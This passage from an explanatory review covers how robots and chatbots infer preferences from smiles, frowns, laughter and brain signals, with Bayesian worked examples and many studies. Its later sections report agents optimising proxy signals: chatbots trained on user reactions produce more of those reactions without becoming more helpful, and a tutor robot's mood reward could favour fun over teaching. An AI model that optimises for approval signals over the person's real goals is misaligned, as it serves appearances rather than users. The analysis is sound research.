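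The 60% in the music example could come from such a sum. Suppose an owner who likes the music is pleased by 60% of the songs and smiles during 80% of those. They also smile politely during 30% of the rest. The share of songs during which they smile is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Splitting the figure is useful because its parts can change separately. A robot that learned its owner had become less polite could lower the 30% without relearning what pleases them.

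Ong and colleagues also give a formula for cases where the face and the situation conflict. They multiply the probability of the emotion given the outcome by its probability given the expression, and divide by how common the emotion is in general. Suppose that people are happy half the time, that 10% of people who have just lost a job are happy, and that 80% of people who are smiling are happy. The formula then gives a 31% chance that a smiling friend who has just lost their job is happy. It assumes that the face and the situation are independent pieces of evidence about the emotion. People's judgements matched the formula well in Ong and colleagues' experiments with simple gambles. However, *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (2024) reports that people combine the two sources less than the formula predicts, and that how much they combine them depends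 on the emotion and the observer.

In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how well people can infer what someone believes and wants from their facial expression. Participants read that a plane had crashed on a route often flown by John, Grace's coworker. Grace might have wanted John to live or to die, and might have believed he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had died, saw a photograph of Grace's face when she found out, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of belief and desire was.

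Participants worked out what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but identified the right combination of belief and desire in only two. Other participants also saw Grace's reaction to the outcome she expected, before she knew the truth, and they gave the right combination the highest rating in all eight versions. For instance, if she looked sad at first and happy afterwards, she must have been wrong about which plane John was on. A robot could do the same by watching its owner's face both when it announces a song and when the song starts.

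In another version, Grace put a white powder in her coworker's coffee. Participants did well when her wishes and beliefs explained her action, such as when she wanted him alive and thought the powder was sugar. They did badly when she wanted him alive but thought it was poison, even after seeing both of her reactions. People seem to assume so strongly that others act sensibly that they discount facial expressions suggesting otherwise.

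Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with the output of a Bayesian model. The model used other participants' judgments of how plausible each combination was to begin with and how well each face fitted it. Its output correlated with the ratings at 0.95 or more in every experiment, while the correlation for a version that left out Grace's face never exceeded 0.53.

These results show that people's inferences from faces are consistent with their assumptions about faces, but not that the assumptions are true. Grace was fictional, and the researchers built her expressions to fit her wishes. A real person who was glad that a coworker had died would probably try not to smile. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that masked and mixed emotions would make such inferences harder in real life.

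The part of the formula that predicts emotions from desires also needs a model. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built one for a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model starts from a player's choice and infers how much they care about money, fairness and their reputation. It then calculates how well the outcome satisfied those desires, how it compares with what the player expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It uses these appraisals to predict how strongly the player feels each of 20 emotions.

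The model's predictions agreed well with those of human observers (concordance correlation coefficient 0.854). Players whose opponent steals win nothing whether they split or steal, but both the model and the observers expected more envy from those who had split and more regret from those who had also stolen. Money alone could not explain the observers' predictions, so an agent that assumed people react only to what they receive would misread many reactions.

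Houlihan and colleagues set out to model how people think emotions work, so they did not check what the players felt. An agent would still need to link each emotion to a facial expression, and envy and regret have no distinctive one.

### Reading a partner's intentions

Inverse appraisal is most useful to an agent when it has to decide whether to trust someone. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

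Forty people played 25 rounds against Ethan, an animated character on a screen. With every participant, Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. For half of the participants, he looked joyful when both had cooperated and regretful when he had exploited them. For the other half, these expressions were swapped. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds in the first group and 24% in the second. The effect of Ethan's smile therefore depended on whether it followed mutual cooperation or exploitation.

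In a second experiment, 926 people imagined a single round with Ethan and rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate next. Some saw his face, while others read a statement such as "I like this outcome". After mutual cooperation, the average rating was 4.9 with a joyful face, 4.7 with the statement and 3.7 with neither. When Ethan had exploited them, regret raised the rating from 3.2 to 4.6 if he showed it on his face and to 5.0 if he put it in words. Joy made no difference in that case, perhaps because people had already inferred his intentions from his defection. The similar effects of faces and statements suggest that people used Ethan's face to infer how he judged the outcome, rather than just catching his mood.

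Ethan's expressions followed a script, and a separate group had confirmed that they were easy to recognise. The experiments therefore show how people interpret clear expressions. They don't show whether real opponents' faces reveal their plans, and a player who intends to defect again has good reason to look sorry.

*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a calculation an agent could run. The model represents a player's preferences as an angle θ, and an outcome's value to that player is cos θ times their own points plus sin θ times the other player's. At 0° the player cares only about their own points, and at 45° they care equally about both. After each round, the model updates its estimate of θ from the player's move and expression. In one game, the estimate began at 0° because the partner had a bad reputation.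 After 20 rounds in which the partner played generously, showing joy after cooperation and regret after defection, the estimate had reached 41° and the model estimated a 69% chance that the partner would cooperate.

Terada and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 711 people who had played against such partners. Its estimates of θ correlated at only 0.36 with how people rated their partner's reputation, and its predicted chance of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with what people expected. The model of Grace's thoughts did far better, but Wu and colleagues gave it probabilities that people had supplied and compared it with average ratings. Terada and colleagues derived their probabilities from theory, gave moves and expressions equal weight for everyone, and did not check the probabilities against real people's emotions. Some players may have paid more attention to their partner's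 moves than to their partner's expressions.

### Choices and expressions

Deliberate actions are easier to interpret because an agent can assume that people usually choose what they prefer. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this assumption could also be used to interpret new kinds of behaviour. A common version of it is the logit rule, in which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × value of c). A higher β means the person picks the better option more reliably.

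Suppose the owner in the music example has a skip button. Skipping a song is worth 1 to them if they dislike the music and −1 if they like it, while letting it play is worth 0. With β = 2, they will skip with probability 0.88 if they dislike the music and 0.12 if they like it. A single press would raise the robot's belief that they dislike the music from 50% to 88%. The robot learned much less from one detected smile. It could also calculate the probabilities for the button without having watched anyone press it.

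A smile doesn't fit the rule as well, because it isn't clear what the alternatives are or what the owner gains by smiling. On Fridlund and Crivelli's view of expressions as ways to influence others, a smile can have value, such as keeping a host happy, and the rule might apply. But the smile would then reveal how much the person cares about the host's feelings as well as how much they like the music. For involuntary reactions, developers have to measure how often people laugh or smile when they like something and when they don't.

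### When the observation model is wrong

Suppose the robot has a perfect detector but assumes that people smile during only 5% of songs they dislike. Its owner dislikes the music and, being polite, smiles during 30% of it. Each smile multiplies the odds that the owner likes the music by 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. Each song without a smile multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42. To see where this leads, take the natural logarithm of each factor and average them according to how often each happens:

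0.3 × ln(0.6 / 0.05) + 0.7 × ln(0.4 / 0.95) ≈ +0.14

The result is positive, so on average every song moves the robot towards the false conclusion that its owner likes the music. If the robot assumed the correct 30%, the average would be

0.3 × ln(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ −0.18

and it would learn the truth. If the owner smiles during exactly 30% of songs, the two robots' beliefs develop like this:

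| Songs played | Belief in liking if the robot assumes 5% | Belief in liking if the robot assumes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 14% |
| 20 | 94% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

More data therefore makes the first robot's estimate worse. It expects smiles during 60% of songs if the owner likes the music and 5% if not. The observed 30% matches neither rate but fits 60% better, so the robot concludes that the owner likes the music. If the owner smiled politely during fewer than about 26% of songs, the robot would still eventually learn that the owner doesn't like the music, but more slowly.

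The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a robot correctly assumes that most people smile during 60% of songs they like and 30% of those they don't, but its owner has a condition such as Parkinson's disease and smiles during only 20% of songs they love. After 20 songs, the robot would estimate about a 0.2% chance that the owner likes the music.

An agent can detect some of these errors by checking whether the evidence fits any of its hypotheses. If the polite owner had liked the music and smiled as often as the first robot assumed, the chance of 15 or fewer smiles in 50 songs would be less than one in ten thousand. Under the robot's other hypothesis, 15 or more smiles would be even less likely. A robot that checked this would have a reason to doubt its observation model rather than become more certain.

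The robot could try to learn how polite the owner is too, but it can't do this from smiles alone, because someone who smiles during 30% of songs could be a polite person who dislikes the music or a reserved one who likes it. If the owner smiles more during jazz than folk, the robot can infer which they prefer, but not whether they would rather have silence. It needs other evidence, such as the owner's ratings of a few songs, to learn how that person smiles at music they like and dislike. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by paying observers according to the taxi's score, so the researchers knew what the observers wanted when training the network. They warn that the result may not suit people who were poorly represented in the training data.

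The robot may also be wrong about what the person believes. Someone might frown at a new route because they think there is a traffic jam ahead, although the road is clear and the route would get them home sooner. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that a good enough model of how people choose can separate what they want from what they believe. The model assumes that people score an incomplete course of action by the reward so far plus the reward they expect to follow, and that this expectation may be mistaken. In a test, two simulated people had the same goal but different beliefs, and the method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. However, the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, and no comparably precise model exists for frowns.

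### What the person is reacting to

The owner might be smiling at a text message rather than the music, a possibility the example has ignored so far. Suppose the owner is paying attention to something else half the time, and then smiles during 30% of songs whether or not they like the music. Even with a perfect detector, one smile would raise the robot's estimate of the probability that they like the music to only 60%, instead of 67%. Cui and colleagues avoided much of this problem because their observers sat in an isolated room and watched the agent. They suggest inferring whether a reaction is relevant as a next step, since people at home usually have other things to do.

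Even when the person is watching, delay makes it harder to find what caused a reaction. In the taxi game, reactions were most likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early ones presumably came from observers who saw the taxi heading for a parked car and winced before it got there. Frowns and nods typically began about a second and a half after the event. If a robot did something new every second, about six of its actions would fall within that 6.4-second window, and any of them could be the cause.

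Cui and colleagues also tried and failed to predict subtler things from the face, such as whether the taxi's latest move was the best one available. They suspect they failed because the recordings for two consecutive moves were nearly identical, but the correct answers could differ. Collisions were easier to predict because uneventful moves usually separated them. A robot could make its owner's reactions easier to interpret by pausing after any action it needs feedback on.

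People may also react to something longer than a single action. In a second task, a robot arm received new commands 40 times a second while it sorted rubbish. Cui and colleagues thought that observers were reacting to the whole attempt to pick up an object and put it in the bin, so they averaged the network's output over the whole movement. An agent that divided time too finely would credit or blame one small movement for a reaction to the whole attempt.

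Even when the agent has found the right event, it may not know what about the event caused the emotion. Ong and colleagues point out that being angry at a bad result is different from being angry at the unfair process that led to it, and that the Bayesian models they reviewed can't represent this difference. If a robot gives the last slice of cake to one child, the other may be angry about the cake or about not being asked. What the robot should do next time depends on which it is, but the scowl may look the same in both cases.

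Expectations change too, often because of what the agent has done. In the gambling experiments by Ong and colleagues, people judged that a player's feelings would depend on both the amount won and how it compared with what the player could expect. Suppose someone is used to coffee they would rate 5 out of 10, then gets a robot that makes coffee they would rate 8. They may beam at the first cup and hardly react to the thirtieth, although they value it just as much. If the robot then makes a cup they would rate 7, they may frown, even though it is still much better than their old coffee. A robot that treated facial expressions as a direct measure of value would conclude that its coffee had been getting steadily worse. The model used by Cui and colleagues does not account for changing expectations, which they list as a limitation.

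Finally, people react to the agent itself. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* found that an artificial opponent's expressions in the prisoner's dilemma strongly affected how players said they felt about each round, while its previous moves strongly affected what they chose to do. An agent that judged a deal by its partner's mood could therefore be measuring the effect of its own expressions. People also tend to copy the expressions they see. If a robot smiles at the start of every song and its owner always smiles back, the owner's smile is equally likely whether or not they like the music, so it should leave the robot's belief that they like it at 50%.

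## Training robots with faces, smiles and laughter

Researchers have been training agents on people's facial reactions since at least 2007, mostly on small tasks for which the researchers already knew the right answer. Agents can learn something from faces, but usually less than from button presses, and software interprets the expressions of people it has trained on far better than those of strangers. In most of these experiments, the person wanted something unrelated to emotion, such as a taxi that finds passengers, and their face was only a clue to how well the agent was doing. In a few, such as an experiment with a joke-telling robot, making people smile was a large part of the goal.

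### From buttons to faces

Many of these projects build on TAMER, a method that Brad Knox and Peter Stone introduced in the late 2000s, inspired by clicker training for animals. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour, worth +1, and another for bad behaviour, worth −1. The agent learns to predict what feedback the person would give for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the prediction is a weighted sum, w·Φ(s, a), where Φ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and the action. After feedback h, the weights change as follows:

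w ← w + α(h − w·Φ(s, a))Φ(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate. If the agent predicted 0.2 and the person pressed the +1 key, the error is 0.8, and the agent will predict a higher value next time.

People take a moment to react, so TAMER spreads each key press over several recent actions. Suppose an agent acts once a second, and 30% of key presses come within a second of the action they refer to and the other 70% come one to two seconds after. A press of +1 then counts as +0.3 for the latest action and +0.7 for the one before.

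The original TAMER agent chooses actions based only on the next piece of feedback, which would be a bad idea in ordinary reinforcement learning. It can work here because people think ahead when they give feedback. For example, someone who approves when the agent turns towards a door has usually already considered what is behind it.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used TAMER to teach an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. When one of the researchers gave feedback by pressing keys, the agent reached a score of 120 within 12 games, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed about 500. But people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later, so the researchers wanted to know whether facial expressions could replace key presses.

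Li and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Joost Broekens in which a robot learned faster when an observer's facial expressions added to its reward. The observer wore nine stickers on their face to help the software recognise the expressions.

For their own study, Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, and had usable data from 498. Families and groups of friends sat in the same room, and each person trained their own Mario for up to 15 minutes. Everyone used the keys while a camera filmed their face. The researchers told about half of them that happy and sad expressions would also count as feedback, but only the key presses trained the agents, because reading faces live in a museum was too difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of others in their group.

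Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to look at the two seconds of video around each key press and guess which key the person had pressed. They tested it on people it had not seen before:

| What the visitors had | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Neither the instruction nor the leaderboard | 66% |
| Instruction that faces would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. Visitors who thought their faces counted moved their mouths more, which suggests that they exaggerated. The 66% is therefore the most relevant figure for an owner who isn't trying to communicate with a robot. It may still overestimate the accuracy for such an owner, since even the visitors it comes from were deliberately teaching the agent with the keys.

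Li and colleagues then simulated learning from faces alone by replacing each recorded key press with the network's guess. In the first three groups, the agents did only slightly better than agents that received random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the correct key each time. The network's task was also easier than a household robot's would be, because it processed only moments when someone had pressed a key and never had to determine whether a facial expression was about the agent.

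The agents' scores fell later in training, partly because visitors started teaching Mario other things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Running to the right earned the most points, and visitors had to get him to stop doing that to teach him these things. An agent could therefore lose points by doing what its trainer wanted.

Another way to deal with trainers who lose interest is to let the agent learn from the task as well. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, gave their agent two sets of predictions. Q(s, a) estimates the long-term reward from the task, such as a point for reaching the end of a maze, and H(s, a) estimates the person's feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

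α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The two weights start out equal, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 7,000 steps. The person guides the agent at first, and the task's own reward gradually takes over.

Arakawa and colleagues compared this method with others using simulated people, who approved when the agent moved closer to its goal. When the feedback stopped after 30 runs, an agent that had learned from feedback alone stopped improving, while theirs kept improving. When feedback often arrived a step or two late, the simpler method of adding it directly to the task's reward worked no better than ignoring the person.

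A real person also trained a small robot car to drive through a maze. A camera watched the person's face, and the software counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The software confused positive and negative about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. Random errors are fairly harmless. If 15% of reactions to a good move have the wrong sign, the average is still 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7. The errors would not average out if the person found it funny whenever the car hit a wall.

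According to Cui and colleagues, people in earlier projects such as these were told to teach with their faces, although only half the museum visitors were. A smile put on for the robot is explicit feedback, much like a key press. It is easier to interpret than a spontaneous smile, but the person has to keep making the effort.

### Watching a taxi without teaching it

Cui and colleagues wanted to learn from people who were not trying to teach, so they told participants only that their reactions would be recorded for research. The 17 participants, mostly computer science students with an average age of 20, each watched three runs of the taxi game, in which the rewards were +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car.

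The participants' pay depended on the score. Each started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 per run to lease a taxi, and gained or lost a dollar for every point. They drove the taxi themselves beforehand and chose which vehicle to lease, although the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi switched at random between looking for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so it made many mistakes for participants to react to.

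Before training any software, six of the researchers tested whether they could interpret the reactions themselves. Each watched one recording of every participant's face next to a version of the game with the objects hidden behind coloured squares, then ranked the three kinds of object by how much each seemed to be worth. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measured the accuracy of their rankings. It is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for guessing. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

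The researchers' average τ was 0.21, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher reached 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to beat guessing by a statistically significant margin. One did worse than guessing. The faces evidently contained useful information, but most of the researchers couldn't extract much of it, even though they knew exactly what could happen in the game.

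They then trained the "reaction mapping", the neural network that estimates the score from an observer's face. An earlier version of OpenFace measured action units and head position in every video frame. To detect nods and head shakes, the researchers also calculated how quickly the head was moving back and forth. The network received the measurements from a short period starting at each event. The researchers also trained it to predict gestures that two of them had marked by hand, such as smiles, pouts and eye-rolls. This extra task helped it learn from a small amount of data.

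The network took input only from the person watching the game, not from the game itself. This makes reactions harder to interpret, but it means the same network could in principle be used for a completely different task.

In the first of three tests, Cui and colleagues kept one run per participant out of the training data and used the network to rank the objects in those runs. It did significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). But it had trained on other recordings of the same 17 people, so this result doesn't show how well it would work on people it hadn't trained on.

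The second test was live, with ten new people. Each watched a single run while the agent updated its beliefs about what the objects were worth and acted on the most likely ranking. In nine of the ten sessions, the agent scored higher than a random policy would. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking that put passengers first, which led to the best behaviour. A random choice of ranking would do that a third of the time. The agent became nearly certain that passengers came first in only three sessions.

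Because of the pandemic, these ten people were all friends of the researchers and took part from home. They were not paid and had not practised driving the taxi. The method mostly worked without money at stake, which is encouraging, but a researcher's friends may watch more attentively than a typical customer would.

For the third test, 14 of the original participants watched the rubbish-sorting robot arm. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. Cui and colleagues ranked eight attempts by the robot using the network's average estimates of how positive the reactions were. The network had trained only on reactions to the taxi, yet its ranking correlated with the true results (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is the best evidence in the paper that a reaction mapping can carry over to another task. But each attempt's score was an average over about a dozen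 people, which would cancel out much of the difference between individuals, and a robot at home usually has only one or two people to watch.

The payment scheme limits what we can conclude from the experiment, because all participants wanted the same thing and knew exactly how good or bad each event was. Someone watching a robot fold towels may have no firm opinion about the result, and will probably react less to a badly folded towel than to losing $5. The sample was also small. The 17 participants were young and nearly all already familiar with AI and robotics, so we can learn little from their reactions about how the mapping would work for older people or those with less expressive faces.

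### Noticing a robot's mistakes

A robot can also use people's reactions to detect that something has gone wrong. This is simpler than learning what the person wants, because the robot only has to learn when to stop and check.

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, showed 30 people videos in which a robot failed, a person failed or nothing went wrong. In one video, a robot fell over while playing football. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at their chin and cheeks, and software reconstructed their expressions from the images. A neckband still works when the person turns their head or walks around.

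The study had usable data from 25 participants. Its best model correctly identified whether people not in its training data were reacting to a failure 65.8% of the time. A model that used an ordinary camera and OpenFace was right 60.6% of the time. Neither figure is impressive, because about 58% of the video frames were in the "no failure" category, so a program that always gave that answer would do almost as well.

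Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the model trained on 5% of a participant's own data and was tested on the rest. But the researchers selected the 5% at random, so the model had probably trained on moments almost identical to some in the test. It would be more informative to train on a person's reactions to some videos and test on their reactions to others. If accuracy stayed high, a short calibration session with a robot's owner could solve much of the problem.

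In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) used recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times in a row. Their best model detected errors with an even higher accuracy, 93.5%, after training on the same person. This figure has the same problem, because they also shuffled the frames before dividing them into training and test data. They labelled every frame before the first failure "no error" and every frame after it "error", so the model could have scored well just by detecting small differences between the beginning and the end of a conversation.

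When Liu and colleagues trained the model on reactions to the first failure and tested it on reactions to later ones, accuracy fell to 74%. People's reactions had changed, since they tend to be confused by a robot's first mistake and visibly frustrated by its third.

A 2026 contest makes it harder to overestimate performance, because none of the people in the test data appear in the training data. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) provided webcam recordings of 45 people at home watching videos of failures and of uneventful scenes. The organisers' baseline model had a macro-F1 of 0.50 on the nine people in the test. Since 87% of the test clips showed reactions to failures, a program that labelled every clip as a reaction to failure would score about 0.46.

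In a second part of the contest, on anticipation, another 29 people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The baseline was only slightly better than guessing at identifying their predictions from their faces alone, with an AUC of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for guessing. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the contest.

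A weak detector can still be useful if the robot asks before acting on its output. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that does this. Software checks the person's face for signs that something is wrong, and flags a possible error if it finds them in more than half of a four-second window. A language model also checks their speech for remarks that suggest a problem without naming one. The robot ignores these signals if it hasn't moved in the last three seconds, because it probably didn't cause the reaction. Otherwise, it pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says that all is well, the robot temporarily becomes less sensitive to their facial expressions.

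Stiber and colleagues tested the robot with 28 people, who built a small bench with it and then gave it instructions for packing boxes. The researchers had programmed it to make mistakes, such as putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. For half the participants, the robot could detect errors only when they reported them. The version that also watched and listened for reactions detected errors sooner, and participants rated it as a better teammate. This version also worked for packing, even though its face model had been trained only on reactions from an assembly task.

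The robot didn't learn to avoid the mistakes, since it only apologised and carried out a recovery that the researchers had programmed in advance. But its approach of responding to a frown by asking a question would also suit a robot that learns, because the answer is much clearer than the frown.

### Brain signals as reward

Another way to get around polite smiles and blank faces is to record brain responses. When people see a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. It is involuntary, so people can't easily hide it.

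Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used the brain's error response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past other objects. A neural network estimated the probability p that a stretch of brain activity contained this response, and the agent received a reward of 1 − p. It also received a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions.

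In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals and in none without them. With a detailed, hand-designed reward based on how closely the arm followed an ideal path, it succeeded in 54%. Kim calls the brain signals comparable to this reward, which is generous given the gap of 15 percentage points, though results varied widely with both.

More importantly, nobody watched the arm during training. Instead, the computer replayed brain signals recorded from 12 people as they watched a different robot in an earlier study. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from feedback as noisy as real brain signals, but not that people would produce useful signals while watching this arm, especially over 150,000 training steps.

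Even a perfect reading of the error response would show only what the person thought was a mistake, and the person could be wrong. They would also have to wear an electrode cap, which is more of a burden than pressing a button.

### A robot that learns which jokes work

Weber and colleagues built a joke-telling robot that aimed to make one person laugh and smile as much as possible. The robot, a Reeti with a movable face, could tell three types of joke, pull faces, make funny noises and combine some of these. It had 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It learned which category the listener liked and then picked an example from it at random, so that it wouldn't keep telling the same joke.

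A webcam and the microphone in the listener's headphones provided a probability of smiling and a probability of laughter 2.5 times a second. The reward for each action was

R = ½ × (mean smile probability) + ½ × (mean laughter probability)

The robot counted only reactions after the punchline, or from the beginning for grimaces and sounds. It averaged the laughter probability over only the readings in which it detected laughter, so a short, clear laugh added as much to the reward as a long one. Suppose that in the four seconds after a punchline the smile probability averages 0.6, and the software detects laughter in two of the ten readings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The reward is then 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the eight readings without laughter counted as zeros, it would be 0.38.

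The robot began by trying every category once. After that, it chose the category with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Its estimate depended on how amused the listener already was:

Q(s, a) = w₁ × (current smile probability) + w₂ × (current laughter probability)

Each category has its own two weights, which the robot adjusts after every action to bring the estimate closer to the reward it received. It can then learn, for example, that a grimace works well on someone who is already laughing. But if the listener is not smiling or laughing when the robot chooses, both probabilities are close to zero, so the estimated reward is almost equally low for every category. The weights also hardly change, because the size of each adjustment depends on the same probabilities, so the robot would learn most slowly from the people who are hardest to amuse.

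Weber and colleagues tested the robot with 24 students. Each student had one session with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose actions at random, without knowing which was which. Each session had 25 actions and lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Half the students started with the learning robot.

On average across both sessions, the learning robot had no obvious advantage over the random one. But in the first session, the 12 students with the learning robot were significantly more amused than the 12 with the random one, and the effect was large (d = 0.87, meaning the group averages were 0.87 standard deviations apart). The groups swapped robots for the second session, but the students who had started with the learning robot were still more amused.

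Weber and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. On their account, students who started with a funny robot continued to enjoy themselves when it stopped adapting, and those who started with a dull one didn't warm to it later. If so, a robot would need to learn someone's sense of humour within its first few jokes. But the results would look the same if the students in the first group just laughed more easily. Both groups rated their own sense of humour similarly, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people can appreciate humour without laughing much. Comparing each student's two sessions avoids the problem, and it showed no clear benefit from the robot's learning.

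The students' stated preferences did not match their laughter either. About 18 of the 24 laughed at least as much in their first session as in their second, whichever robot they used first. Yet 54% said they preferred the robot from the second session, and 25% preferred the one from the first.

Variety may explain some of this. In 88% of its sessions, the learning robot chose the same category at least seven times out of 25, while the random robot did so in 17%. Students sometimes rated the random robot funnier, and Weber and colleagues suspect that the students liked being surprised.

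Timing also caused a few errors. Some students took a while to get a joke and laughed after the robot had moved on, so their laughter was credited to its next action.

### Drawings that make people smile

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used facial reactions to improve a program that draws simple sketches of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They first checked how the reactions related to sketch quality in a pilot study with seven people and 30 sketches. Quality ratings correlated positively with signs of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with frowning in concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The researchers measured each expression relative to the person's own average, so that someone with a naturally serious face wouldn't seem to dislike everything.

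They then recorded the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. The drawing program represents each sketch as a list of 128 numbers. One neural network learned to predict people's reactions from these numbers, and a second learned to change the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. Fewer than 70 sketches of each kind were enough to visibly improve the drawings. The new cats had larger, smiling faces and whiskers, and the new rhinoceroses looked more like rhinoceroses.

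In the final tests, neither the researchers nor the participants knew which program had produced which sketch. In the first, 76 people showed significantly more amusement and less sadness at the new program's sketches. In the second, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and picked the new program's 2,843 times (62%) and the old program's 1,770 times (38%). The second result is stronger evidence that the sketches had improved, because people chose them deliberately, while the program had learned only from facial expressions.

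People had many other reasons to smile. Some were amused that a computer was drawing, or by their own face on the screen, and one person beamed at little more than a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen in a session. Jaques and colleagues could make progress despite this noise because they had reactions from many people and only needed to know which sketches did better on average. A robot with one owner would collect such evidence more slowly.

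### When a laugh is the aim

Laughter is the goal when the person would count the laugh itself as a success. For the people watching the taxi, a laugh was only evidence of how well the taxi was doing, since they would still have lost $5 if it had hit a parked car in a way that made everyone laugh. The students listening to the Reeti robot had no other stake in what it did, so a joke that made them laugh had mostly achieved its purpose.

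This affects how precisely the robot must identify what caused a reaction. The taxi has to distinguish smiles in response to the passenger from smiles in response to anything else, because only the passenger is valuable. A comedian robot needs less precision. If puns told with a silly face get laughs, it can tell more of them without working out whether the pun or the face caused the laughter. But it still has to distinguish laughter at its performance from polite laughter.

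A comedian robot also needs feedback for longer than a robot taxi does. Once the taxi has learned that passengers are valuable, more smiles teach it almost nothing, and it could keep driving well with the camera off. Jokes get less funny with repetition, so the comedian robot has to keep checking whether its material still works.

Even in comedy, laughter does not always match what people want. Weber and colleagues measured amusement with the same number their robot was learning to increase. When they asked the students which robot they preferred, the learning robot was not the clear favourite. They describe a stand-up robot by Heather Knight and colleagues that listened for laughter and applause, and also took feedback from green or red cards that spectators could hold up.

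Goren Gordon and colleagues (2016) put a robot that taught a second language in preschool classrooms, where 34 children used it over two months. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, software estimated each child's valence and engagement from their face, and the robot's reward was a weighted sum of the two. The robot used this reward to adapt how it motivated each child. Iolanda Leite and colleagues similarly trained a robot that played chess with children, but rewarded it for the change in a child's valence after it had offered support. That is a better measure of what the robot contributed, since the robot gets no reward merely because a child was already cheerful.

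Keeping a child interested and in good spirits is part of a tutor's job, so these reactions are part of the goal. But the lessons are supposed to teach a language, and neither valence nor engagement measures how many words a child has learned. This reward alone would not favor a difficult exercise that teaches ten new words over an enjoyable game that teaches none. The robot could use the child's face to decide when to offer encouragement or take a break, but it would need something like a vocabulary test to find out which exercises teach new words.

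## Training chatbots and voice assistants on users' reactions

A text chatbot can't see a smile or hear a laugh, so developers have looked for reactions in what people type, how long they stay and which replies they mark with a heart. Training on such signals usually produces more of them, but it is less clear that this improves the chatbot. One study found no improvement in users' ratings, and Meta found that its chatbot became less helpful. Voice assistants can also use tone, and several now adapt their replies to how the user sounds. One company says its assistant also learns from how users sound, but the company's own statement is the only evidence for this.

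### Counting "ha"

Natasha Jaques, who led the experiment with sketches, soon applied the same idea to conversation. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website and let people talk to them about anything. Over several months they collected 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and the chatbot's reply. The chatbots were small neural networks trained on film dialogue and Reddit threads, and they were far weaker than today's.

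The researchers then computed rewards from the text of these conversations:

- **Sentiment:** Software trained on tweets estimated which of 64 emojis best fitted the user's message, and the researchers gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. A separate reward went to conversations whose happiest moment came after their unhappiest one.
- **Words typed:** The chatbot earned more when the user wrote a longer answer.
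- **Conversation length:** Each reply earned a share of the total number of turns.
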